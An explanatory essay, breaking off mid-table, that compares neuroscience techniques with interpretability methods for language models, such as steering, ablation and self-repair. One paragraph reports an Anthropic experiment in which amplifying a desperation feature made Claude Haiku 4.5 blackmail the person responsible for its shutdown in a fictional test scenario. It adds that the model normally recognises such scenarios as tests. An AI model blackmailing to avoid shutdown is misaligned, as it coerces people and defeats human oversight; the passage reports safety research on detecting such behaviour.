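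Clinical progress has been slow. Wang (2026), writing on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that the first patient in a trial based on Pan's work was treated in 2016, and that the trial was still in its early safety phase ten years later. Thomas Perlmann, secretary-general of the assembly that awards the Nobel Prize, described optogenetics as mainly a tool for basic research. This history is relevant when developers compare interpretability to a medical scan, because a method can transform laboratory work for two decades and still have little effect on patients.

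### Steering outside the normal range

Interpretability researchers can change a model's activations directly, so they didn't need an invention like channelrhodopsin. They also know exactly what they changed when they add α*v* to an activation, whereas an optogenetics researcher has to estimate how many neurons responded to the light.

Steering can still produce unnatural activity. Suppose *v* has length 1 and, in ordinary text, the activation's component along *v* averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Steering with α = 8 moves that component eight standard deviations from its average, probably beyond any value it took in training. Anthropic's researchers set Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value. The experiment showed that the feature could influence what the model said, but not that it does so at normal strength.

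Activation patching avoids extreme values because it copies activations from a real run, but it can still create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. For example, a researcher might copy one layer's activations from a sentence about Paris into a run about Tokyo while the rest of the network is still processing Tokyo.

Some of the controls from optogenetics would work here too. Researchers can add a random vector of the same length, much as neuroscientists shine light on animals without the opsin. If refusals fall just as much, the effect isn't specific to the original direction. Researchers can also start with a small α and check whether the effect appears while the activation is still within its normal range.

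### Which features steer a model

A feature with a convincing description may still have no effect when researchers change it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), an informal note from May, describes two features that were active when a model was asked the colour of grass. Both seemed to represent green, and they responded to similar text and promoted similar words. Inhibiting one changed the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the other did nothing.

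The researchers then looked at which later features each one influenced, giving more weight to connections between features that tend to be active together. The feature that had no effect was connected to features for writing colours as computer codes, so the researchers inhibited it while asking for the code for green. The answer changed from green's code to blue's.

To see how well this works in general, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features by how likely each was to be the one. The score for the correct feature was

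(rank − 1)/(number of features − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Text that activates it, plus the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the usual descriptions, Opus did little better than guessing. Its score of 0.457 would put the correct feature at an average rank of 2.8 in a group of five. Adding the connections improved the score to 0.355, which would put the correct feature at 2.4, but that isn't enough for researchers to skip the intervention. The test covered only ten groups, and Anthropic chose features that looked alike, so the scores don't show how often descriptions mislead in general.

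The researchers inhibited features by multiplying each one's value by a negative number. This again raises the problem of unnatural activity, because features in this kind of dictionary are normally zero or positive. With a multiplier of −2, for example, a value of 4 would become −8. Setting the value to zero would be closer to silencing a neuron, and some of the effects might disappear in that milder test.

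The same note describes a test more relevant to safety. In a fictional scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. The researchers found several features related to desperation, but only one made the model blackmail when they amplified it. It was also the only one whose connections suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation rather than discussing it. A company that monitored the wrong feature could miss the behaviour, though the experiment doesn't show that this feature would cause blackmail without being amplified.

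### Whether easy intervention settles causes faster

Interpretability researchers can find out in minutes whether a component influences an output, while neuroscientists may need months to breed mice, inject a virus, train the animals and check where the opsin went. But quick experiments don't necessarily bring quick agreement, as the example of the two green features shows. A team that asked only about grass would conclude that the computer-code feature had no causal role, and would disagree with a team that asked for colour codes, even though each was right about its own prompt.

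Neuroscientists can agree on causes more easily partly because cell types differ in their genes. A second lab can usually use those differences to target the same type in other animals without accepting the first lab's theory of what the cells do. Interpretability researchers can share a feature's exact direction, but a newly trained autoencoder may not find it again, and a different model has no directly matching direction. Another lab studying the same model can therefore repeat the intervention exactly and still doubt that the feature is a real part of how the model works.

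## Temporary silencing and permanent damage compared

In 2015 Otchy, Ölveczky and colleagues at Harvard reported that rats and zebra finches lost a learned skill when the researchers temporarily silenced one brain area, but rats and finches that had permanently lost that area kept the skill. If an animal needs a brain area for a skill, destroying the area should do at least as much harm as silencing it temporarily.

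### The rat that could still press the lever

Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes an experiment in which Ölveczky's team trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern. When the team injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily shuts off neurons, into a part of the motor cortex involved in moving the paws, the rats could no longer do the task. One injection accidentally damaged a rat's cortex, so Ölveczky used a toxin to destroy that part of it permanently. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly, although it hadn't done the task since the damage. The team got the same result in more rats. Using light to make motor cortex neurons fire impaired the task, as muscimol had.

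When the researchers injected muscimol into the finches' Nif, an area that connects to neurons essential for song, the birds' songs lost their structure. Permanent damage to Nif, the song region in the example from Hu and colleagues, disrupts singing only at first. Tests done soon after the damage might therefore have agreed with the muscimol result. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, describes a similar pattern, in which deficits are usually worst soon after an area stops working and performance may keep changing for a long time.

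### Disturbed neighbours or a reorganised brain

One explanation is that silencing an area disturbs healthy areas downstream, which normally receive steady input from it. They malfunction when that input suddenly stops and recover once they adjust to its absence. The other explanation is that the area did perform the function, and another area took over after its loss. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) calls an area "permissive" if other areas merely need its input to work normally, and "instructive" if it supplies information that the task requires.

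Ölveczky's team favoured the first explanation, arguing that a brain can't move a skill to another circuit without practice, and the lesioned rat had had none. The finches provide more direct evidence, because their song recovered once activity in the downstream area had readjusted. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi told Williams, in *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, that people could have suspected such distant effects but nobody had shown them so explicitly.

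Other experiments fit the second explanation better. Quintana and colleagues describe mice that lost the part of the cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. The mice could perform a whisker task again within about two days, but the recovery depended on experience, which suggests learning. In another study, mice that had learned to tell tones apart recovered this ability within hours of losing their auditory cortex, but not when researchers silenced the same area with light for as long. If downstream areas only had to get used to the missing input, the mice should have recovered during silencing too. Damage itself may therefore trigger compensation.

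Later work on finches supports the idea that a circuit can readjust without relearning. In *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits*, researchers used a toxin to silence inhibitory neurons in HVC, a song area that receives input from Nif. The birds' song deteriorated quickly, then recovered over several weeks. The recovery didn't require lMAN, a region that birds normally need for vocal learning.

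*Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that shining light on Nif's nerve endings in HVC for 200 milliseconds at a time while four birds sang didn't disrupt their song. The same kind of stimulation had changed HVC's activity in anaesthetised birds. This doesn't contradict the 2015 result, because muscimol acts for much longer and on all of Nif's outputs, but it suggests that briefly disturbing this one input to HVC isn't enough to ruin a song.

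### Silencing an area for a whole session

Quintana and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a reversible substitute for a lesion. They trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns and gave neurons in the primary visual cortex a protein that silences them under blue light. The experiment had three stages:

1. The light came on during a third of the trials. The mice did much worse on those trials.
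2. The light stayed on throughout each daily session, which lasted about an hour, for six days. By the first full day, the mice had recovered most of their ability.
3. The light again came on during only a third of the trials. The deficit returned within the first half-session.

Brief silencing should no longer have mattered in the third stage if a downstream area had lastingly adjusted to the missing input, or if the mice had permanently moved the task to another circuit. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice use the visual cortex by default and fall back on another area when it is unavailable.

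The data don't support another possible explanation, that a downstream area adjusted and then lost the adjustment once the visual cortex was working again. The visual cortex also worked normally between the daily sessions in the second stage, so each session should have started badly. None of the data showed this pattern.

The weak point is that continuous light reduced firing by only 76% on average, so the mice may have learned to use the remaining activity. In that case, the visual cortex would still be instructive, but a second area would not be needed to explain their performance. Lesion results are also hard to interpret, because when the team destroyed the visual cortex in other mice, many neurons also disappeared from the visual part of the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain. A lasting deficit after a lesion may therefore come partly from damage outside the targeted area.

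### Silencing one side or both

Researchers can also look for a backup by removing two areas together. In primates, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion and silencing techniques, reports that permanent damage to either one causes only a temporary deficit, while damage to both causes a lasting one.

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used temporary silencing in the same way. This is the experiment on mice waiting to make a movement that Hu and colleagues use as an example. Models of such planning activity rely on positive feedback, which can make them sensitive to disturbance, so it was notable that the real activity survived the silencing of one side so well. The reason for silencing both sides becomes clear from what each possible arrangement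 predicts:

| Arrangement | After silencing one side | After silencing both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Each side keeps its own plan, with no link | That side stays disrupted | Both stay disrupted |
| Each side keeps a copy, and they are linked | That side recovers | Both stay disrupted |
| Each side needs the other | Both stay disrupted | Both stay disrupted |
| A third area keeps the plan | That side recovers | Both recover |

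The results in mice matched the second row. Silencing only one side couldn't have ruled out a third area, and silencing only both sides together couldn't have distinguished the first three arrangements. The researchers could follow recovery only until the end of the wait, so a third area that restores the plan slowly is still possible.

*The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports that silencing two forelimb areas in mice impaired performance more than silencing either one alone, even when the light used to silence both was weaker. This result does not show whether the two areas are redundant or whether other areas compensate when only one is silenced, so measuring the neurons was also essential.

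### Three ways to remove a component

In language models, researchers often ablate attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. They can replace a head's output with zeros (zero ablation), its average over many texts (mean ablation) or its output on a different text (resample ablation).

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They asked models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a near-identical one that had the opposite answer. For a unit that helps to distinguish them, the dose is

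*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*)/*Δ*

where *m* is the midpoint of the unit's activations on the two statements, *v* is the replacement value, and *Δ* is the activation on the partner statement minus the original activation. Suppose a unit's activation is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one, so *m* is 5 and *Δ* is −2:

| What replaces the activation on the true statement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
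| Nothing | 6 | 1 |
| An average that falls at the midpoint | 5 | 0 |
| The activation on the false statement | 4 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 |

Only the second replacement removes the information without other effects. Zero ablation makes the unit signal "false" five times as strongly as the real false statement does. Two teams may therefore disagree about the same unit because they ablated it in different ways.

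### Compensation within a single run

In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total. The model uses the final total to give every possible next token a score, called a logit. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the right token while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the head and let later parts respond. The difference between the two is the compensation, or self-repair:

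self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 3 units to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 1. Self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2, so later parts of the model compensated for 2 of the 3 lost units.

Wang and colleagues first noticed this in GPT-2 Small, where some heads seemed to act as backups for others. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues then studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and resample-ablated its layers one at a time. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the most likely token also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

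McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that regrows its heads. Wang and colleagues had suspected that models learn to compensate for missing parts because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model compensated even though it was trained without dropout.

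Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads while models processed ordinary text. Self-repair appeared in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the effect came from a step that nobody would call a backup. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total by a number *S* that reflects its overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number *S′* and everything else counts for more. If no later head or layer responds, the change in the logit is

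(*S*/*S′* − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S′*) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They recommend either holding *S* fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

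The animal experiments of 2015 suggest that silencing a brain area can make it look more important than it is. Self-repair usually causes the opposite mistake, because it hides the importance of the removed component. McGrath and colleagues warn that this could mislead automated searches that rank components by total effect. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about finding the main parts of a circuit, since a few components usually matter far more than the rest, but borderline components could be wrongly included or excluded.

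### Backups and counterweights

The self-repair formula doesn't show how later components compensate for the ablated head. In the example above, another head might start adding 2 units after the ablation. Or a later component that normally subtracts 2 units in response to the first head's 3 might stop doing so. The logit falls by 1 either way, but another component takes over the head's role only in the first case.

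In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for components that take over when others are removed. Their main example is a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Three heads normally supply the name. Removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight known backup heads compensate. To find such backups, they ablate each of the other heads twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows.

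The logic is similar to that of silencing both sides of the mouse brain. The method ranks a real backup above some other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method tested that examines only the intact model. Removing three random heads instead, which did similar damage, lowered the figure to about 40%, worse than guessing. The method therefore depends on knowing the main heads in advance.

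Ahmad and colleagues think that nothing switches on. In four open models, they found one or two units that carried over half of the preference for the right true-or-false answer, then followed what later units did as they weakened that signal. Let *E* be the support that a later unit gives to the right answer. If it waited for a failure, *E* should stay flat and then rise. Instead, 68 of the 81 units and directions they tested followed a roughly straight line:

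*E* = *b* + *γλ*

Here *b* is a baseline and *γ* is the strength of the link to the main units. In 52 cases *γ* was negative, so the later unit counteracts the main units in the ordinary model, and does so less as their signal weakens. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at doses in between.

The two findings may be compatible. If *b* is 2 and *γ* is −2, a unit contributes 0 in the intact model, 2 when the signal is gone and 4 when it is reversed. The unit looks dormant until the ablation, but its contribution follows the same line throughout. Ahmad and colleagues also tested heads in the GPT-2 circuit, and seven of the ten that their intervention could reach behaved as counterweights. But their main evidence comes from one task and one answer position, and the line holds only between doses of 1 and −1.

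*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found signs of both mechanisms in the language model Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, backup heads contributed more and other heads lost almost all of their suppressing effect. When the researchers cut only the direct connections from those ten heads to selected later heads, the suppressing heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly responded. The suppressing heads may therefore respond directly to the ten heads, while the backup heads seem to depend on less direct routes.

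Models also counteract their own activity when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added. The pattern appeared only later in training. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer counteracted it more strongly. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why researchers sometimes have to amplify a feature far beyond its normal range to steer a model. This correction can't be the general cause of self-repair, though, because GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show the pattern.

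### Recovery through further training

The weights stay fixed during this compensation, so it isn't healing. Removing a component permanently and then continuing to train the model is closer to recovery from a lesion. Engineers do something similar when they prune a network to reduce the computation it needs, and further training often restores much of the lost accuracy.

That is good evidence that networks can recover, but accuracy alone doesn't show how. The network might have rebuilt the old computation elsewhere, strengthened a backup or learned a different method. To find out, researchers would have to map the circuit before the removal, immediately after it and again after retraining. They would also need to give an intact copy of the network the same extra training, because training can change a circuit even when nothing has been removed.

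McGrath and colleagues offer a conjecture about how the two kinds of recovery might be related. If training occasionally breaks a component by accident, a network that can compensate immediately will perform better, so training may favour it. This would explain why models have an ability that seems useless in ordinary operation, when no components are ablated.

### Interventions through unused pathways

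Ölveczky told Scientific American that optogenetics may show that a circuit can perform a function without showing that it normally does. Interpretability has a version of this problem called a localisation illusion, in which an intervention changes the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

The risk is easiest to see when researchers patch a single direction in a model's activations. For example, an activation might have two parts, *A* and *B*. *A* is 1 in sentences about Paris and −1 in sentences about Tokyo, but nothing later in the model uses it. *B* affects the answer but is 0 in both kinds of sentence. The activation is therefore (1, 0) for Paris and (−1, 0) for Tokyo.

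Suppose a researcher copies only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from the Paris run into the Tokyo run. That component is 1/√2 for Paris and −1/√2 for Tokyo, so the patch adds √2 times the direction, or (1, 1). The Tokyo activation becomes (0, 1), which raises *B* from 0 to 1, and the answer may change to Paris. The researcher would conclude that the diagonal direction stores the city, although the model never used *B* to distinguish these sentences.

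Researchers disagree about how far this undermines real results, and Ahmad and colleagues note that the claim about dormant pathways is contested. The example proves that the illusion is possible, but a method that searches for useful directions won't necessarily choose such a bad one. It is also hard to tell whether a pathway is unused. *B* might be 0 in these sentences but carry the city in others. The researcher would then have found a real mechanism but tested it on the wrong text.

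Patching the parts separately is a useful check. In the example, copying *A* changes nothing because no later layer reads it, and copying *B* changes nothing because it is 0 in both runs. If a direction works only when it combines two such parts, researchers should look for text in which *B* varies naturally before claiming that the model uses the direction.

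## Testing methods on fully mapped systems

Researchers often can't tell whether an experiment has identified the right circuit, because nobody knows what the right circuit is. A complete map of the connections should help. Neuroscientists now have such maps for a worm and a fly, and two researchers have tried standard neuroscience methods on a computer chip that engineers understand completely.

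### How scientists make a connectome

For a project called MICrONS, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, imaged just under a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain. They worked in five steps:

1. They recorded about 75,900 neurons with the calcium indicator GCaMP6s while the mouse watched videos. A wiring map doesn't require this step, but it let the team match many of the cells they later traced to their activity.
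2. A machine cut the tissue into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People supervised it in shifts, day and night, for 12 days, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several slices in a row.
3. Five electron microscopes photographed the slices over about six months.
4. Software lined up the images, traced each cell from slice to slice and detected 524 million synapses. The team compared its results with 8,611 synapses that people had marked by hand, and estimated that 96% of its detections were right and that it had found 89% of the real synapses.
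5. Proofreaders reconnected pieces of neurons that the software had left separate, and split neurons that it had joined by mistake.

MICrONS has a complete set of images but only a partial wiring diagram, because proofreading the software's traces is slow. The software traced dendrites well, but axons (the long, thin output fibres) often needed between 100 and 1,000 corrections each, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 in a week. The released data contain 84,035 separate neurons, but only 1,433 have proofread axons, and some of those are incomplete. At a week per axon, the rest would take about 1,600 person-years.

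### From 300 neurons to 166,700

The first connectome, published in 1986, was of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Scientists traced it by hand and pieced it together from several worms. The main maps since then are much larger:

| Map | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (1986) | About 300 | About 10,000 |
| Fruit fly larva (2023) | About 3,000 | About 500,000 |
| Hemibrain, part of an adult fly's brain (2020) | About 20,000 largely complete | 14 million |
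| FlyWire, whole brain of a female fly (2024) | 139,255 | 54.5 million |
| MICrONS, part of a mouse's visual cortex (2025) | 84,035, mostly with unfinished axons | 524 million |
| Brain and nerve cord of a male fly (2026) | 166,700 | 124 million |

The synapse counts are hard to compare. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports about 130 million detected synapses in the female fly's brain. The figure of 54.5 million covers only those that the team could assign to proofread neurons at both ends.

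Better software has contributed a lot to the growth in these maps. Proofreading the hemibrain took 50 person-years, while proofreading the whole FlyWire brain took about 33 at similar accuracy. The work per million synapses fell about sixfold, from 3.6 person-years to 0.6. Some of this drop may be because more than half of FlyWire's neurons lie in the optic lobes, where neurons tend to be short. But the FlyWire team also started from images with coarser depth resolution, which had previously been difficult to align and trace.

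The fly maps are a strong case of compounding because this measured gain came with a lot of reuse. FlyWire's annotators started with the cell types that the hemibrain team had proposed. They also found that the two maps largely agreed on strong connections where they overlapped, which was a replication because the hemibrain came from a different fly.

In September 2026, Google's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented the map of the male fly's nervous system that Google made with Janelia and other partners. According to UKRI, the team cut the nervous system into 66 pieces and imaged them for a year with seven electron microscopes. Because the brain is still attached to the nerve cord, scientists can trace a path from the eyes to the legs in one animal. About 95% of the brain's cells are common to both sexes. The other 5% may help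 explain behaviours such as courtship and egg laying.

### Reading function from wiring

Scientists can sometimes guess what a circuit does from its connections alone. Besides its compound eyes, a fly has three small eyes called ocelli on top of its head. Dorkenwald and colleagues traced the path from the ocelli to neurons that run from the brain to the body. The ocellus on a neuron's own side inhibits it, and the one on the opposite side excites it by a closely matched amount. If one side is brighter, the two signals no longer cancel. The team therefore predicts that the fly will roll its head and body to turn the ocelli towards the light.

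*Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) used the same map to predict that six types of cell in the fly's visual system help it see shapes and respond to edges at particular angles. Both predictions are specific enough for experiments to refute. They also relied on a lot of existing knowledge about flies, including which chemicals usually excite neurons and what eyes are for.

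### Predicting activity from a map

The fly's motion-detecting circuit allows a stricter test, because neuroscientists have recorded many of its cells. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built an artificial network with one unit for each of 45,669 neurons and connected the units as the wiring map shows. The voltage *V*ᵢ of neuron *i* follows the rule

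*τ*ᵢ d*V*ᵢ/d*t* = −*V*ᵢ + *R*ᵢ + *I*ᵢ + Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢⱼ*N*ᵢⱼ max(0, *V*ⱼ)

where *I*ᵢ is the light reaching the neuron, if it is a light-sensing cell, and *N*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. The sign *s*ᵢⱼ is 1 if those synapses excite and −1 if they inhibit. The map supplied *N*, and data on gene activity supplied *s*. Nobody had measured how quickly each neuron responds (*τ*), its resting voltage (*R*) or the strength of a single synapse (*a*), so the team set these by training.

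Neurons of the same type shared the same values, so the network had only 734 adjustable numbers for its 1.5 million connections. The team trained it to estimate motion in film clips, without using any recordings from flies.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their network from different starting points and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Scientists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or to darkening, and the median prediction was right for all 32. The network also correctly identified T4 and T5, the two families of cells that detect motion. The researchers knew these answers when they designed the model, so its new predictions will be a better test. One of these is that a cell type called TmY3 may detect motion through a separate pathway.

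The team's controls showed that the network needed both the detailed wiring map and training on the task. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, it still predicted responses to brightening and darkening well but did poorly on motion. When the researchers trained the network but specified only which cell types connect, its predictions were poor.

Even with both, some questions stayed open. One kind of T4 cell detects upward motion. The 50 versions fell into three groups, in which this cell responded to upward motion, to downward motion or to neither:

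| Response of the cell | Average error on the film task |
|---|---|
| Upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The correct group did best, but it beat the group with the opposite answer by less than half a percent. In that opposite group, two types of input cell had also swapped roles. Recording any one of these cells would settle the roles of the others. The map reduced the possibilities to a few, but scientists still needed a recording to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in artificial networks, where several circuits can explain the same behaviour.

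### What the maps leave out

Scientists estimate the missing connection strengths by counting synapses, but Dorkenwald and colleagues note that an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. Synapse counts also vary between flies and between the two sides of one fly. According to *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, connections with more than ten synapses reappear reliably, but their exact strengths vary surprisingly.

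Weak connections are the most likely to be missing from the map. FlyWire's software attached only 44.7% of the receiving ends of synapses to proofread neurons. If it missed each receiving end independently, it would overlook a one-synapse connection 55% of the time, but a ten-synapse connection only 0.3% of the time (0.553¹⁰). To avoid false connections, the team excluded connections with fewer than five detected synapses from its analyses.

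The fly map also leaves out electrical synapses, in which current passes directly between cells. The worm's map includes them, but the images of the fly's brain weren't sharp enough to show them. Wiring doesn't show the effects of neuromodulators either. These are chemicals that change how neurons respond to their other inputs, so a circuit with the same connections can behave differently at different times.

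Finally, each map is a snapshot of one animal, or of a few in the worm's case. The female fly was seven days old. Her connections would have changed if she had lived longer and learned more, and scientists can't image the same brain twice because the method destroys it.

### The simulated fly of 2026

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the emulation had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and produced several behaviours in a physics simulator.

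Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and a first step towards showing how a brain could control a virtual body. It credits earlier work, including the FlyWire map and Lappalainen and colleagues' model.

The FlyWire map can't support the claim of a complete emulation. It covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that move the legs and wings, so a simulation based on it has to get the link between brain and muscles from another source. The simulation also has to assume the synapse strengths and leave out the electrical synapses.

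Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence, because a virtual body can move realistically even if the simulated neurons behave nothing like real ones. Lappalainen and colleagues ran a better test by comparing individual cell types in their model with recordings. The model covers only part of the visual system, but much more evidence supports it.

### A microprocessor as a test animal

Neuroscientists can't use a brain to check whether their methods lead to a full explanation, because nobody has a full explanation of any brain to compare with. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) instead used a computer chip, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers had already dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the circuits and mapped all 3,510 of the main transistors,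 the switches that do the computing. A simulation based on this map is accurate enough to run the original games.

Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adder is built from simpler adders, which are built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether neuroscience methods would lead towards this explanation.

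Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the behaviours of a simulated microprocessor and damaged its transistors one at a time. They counted a game as lost if the chip failed to draw the game's first image. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while damaging any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games when damaged, and 186 each stopped only one.

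Each of those 186 transistors is part of something simple, such as an adder, that one game happened to need while starting up and the others didn't. None is specialised for a game, but a neuroscientist might conclude that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake with a unit that matters for only one of the prompts they tried.

The damage was also unusual because Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, which is more like fixing a unit at an extreme value than removing it. Some transistors might have looked less important if they had been forced off instead.

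Other methods produced results that looked much like real neuroscience:

| Method | Result | How it compares with the real chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "cell types", one of which stores data | There is only one physical type, though the groups partly match the transistors' jobs |
| Comparing switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seem tuned to brightness | The tuned examples have no direct role in setting it |
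| Averaging activity over small regions | Rhythms like those in brains | By-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Several links between parts of the chip | Some are right; the method also missed a real link and reported a false one |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip computes |

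Several of these findings are true, but together they don't explain how the chip carries out an instruction. Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscience's usual analyses may not produce real understanding, regardless of the amount of data. They already had the state of every transistor at every moment, so more data could hardly have helped.

### Objections to the chip study

One objection is that a chip is too unlike a brain. According to *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, engineers design a computer in separate layers so that people working on one can ignore the others. Whoever designed the transistors didn't need to think about video games, so there is little reason for any transistor to correspond to something on the screen. Brains, in contrast, change gradually through development and learning, and each change has to work with everything already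 there. The author thinks this ties the activity of neurons more closely to the outside world, which would explain why neuroscientists find cells that respond to faces.

Training also adjusts all of an artificial network's weights gradually to improve its final output. If the essay is right, neuroscience methods should work better on language models than on chips. The essay cites as evidence the millions of interpretable features that researchers have found. However, Heap and colleagues found features in random networks that were nearly as easy to describe as those in trained ones, which weakens that evidence. Successful steering is better evidence because it shows that at least some features affect what a model does.

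Jonas and Kording accept that chips and brains differ, but reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. The chip has one kind of transistor, no randomness and far fewer parts than a mouse's brain. Their reply addresses the complaint that the test was too hard, but not the essay's argument that learning leaves a kind of order that engineers have no reason to build into a chip.

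The study also left out experiments designed to test a specific hypothesis, which are a large part of good neuroscience. Jonas and Kording concede that if they had known to look for an adder, they could have searched for one. Suppose researchers suspect that a group of transistors adds two binary digits. It should produce these outputs:

| Inputs | Sum digit | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
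| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |

Researchers could make the chip do only addition, check the outputs against the table, and predict which sums would go wrong if they damaged the part that handles carrying. Jonas and Kording ran only the games, partly because neuroscientists can't make an animal repeat a single operation over and over. The chip study is therefore strong evidence against collecting a lot of data and hoping that standard analyses will explain it, but much weaker evidence against neuroscience as a whole.

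Interpretability researchers can run the missing kind of experiment by writing thousands of prompts that differ in only one respect and predicting how a damaged circuit will respond to each. They still have to come up with the right hypothesis, and no textbook describes which components to look for in a language model, such as an adder.

### Planting a mechanism in a network

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes artificial neural networks as a test system closer to the brain. These networks learn complex tasks, and researchers can observe and change every part of them. Lindsay argues that neuroscientists should test how well their tools work on such networks, and lists tools to try. She and the computer scientist David Bau called this test "much-needed" in a 2023 paper, quoted in Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural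 Systems Understanding*. Lindsay has also suggested merging parts of neuroscience and AI research into one field, and told The Transmitter that neuroscience would probably benefit most.

The drawback is that a trained network, unlike the chip, comes without an answer key, because nobody designed the algorithm it uses.

Researchers can test an interpretability method on a network whose mechanism they planted themselves. They can write a short program and convert it directly into the network's weights, or train the network while forcing certain parts to carry out certain steps. They then run the method without giving it the planted mechanism, and score what it finds. Suppose the planted circuit uses 20 of the network's 200 components, and the method reports 30, of which 15 are right. Its precision is 15/30, or 50%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. Both figures matter, because a method that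 reported all 200 components would have perfect recall but a precision of only 10%.

Lappalainen and colleagues similarly tested their own approach against known answers. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and treated these as the brains to be explained. They then copied only the wiring into new networks, trained those on the same task, and measured how closely the responses of matching neurons correlated, with 1 being a perfect match.

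| What the researchers copied | 10% of possible connections present | 80% present |
|---|---|---|
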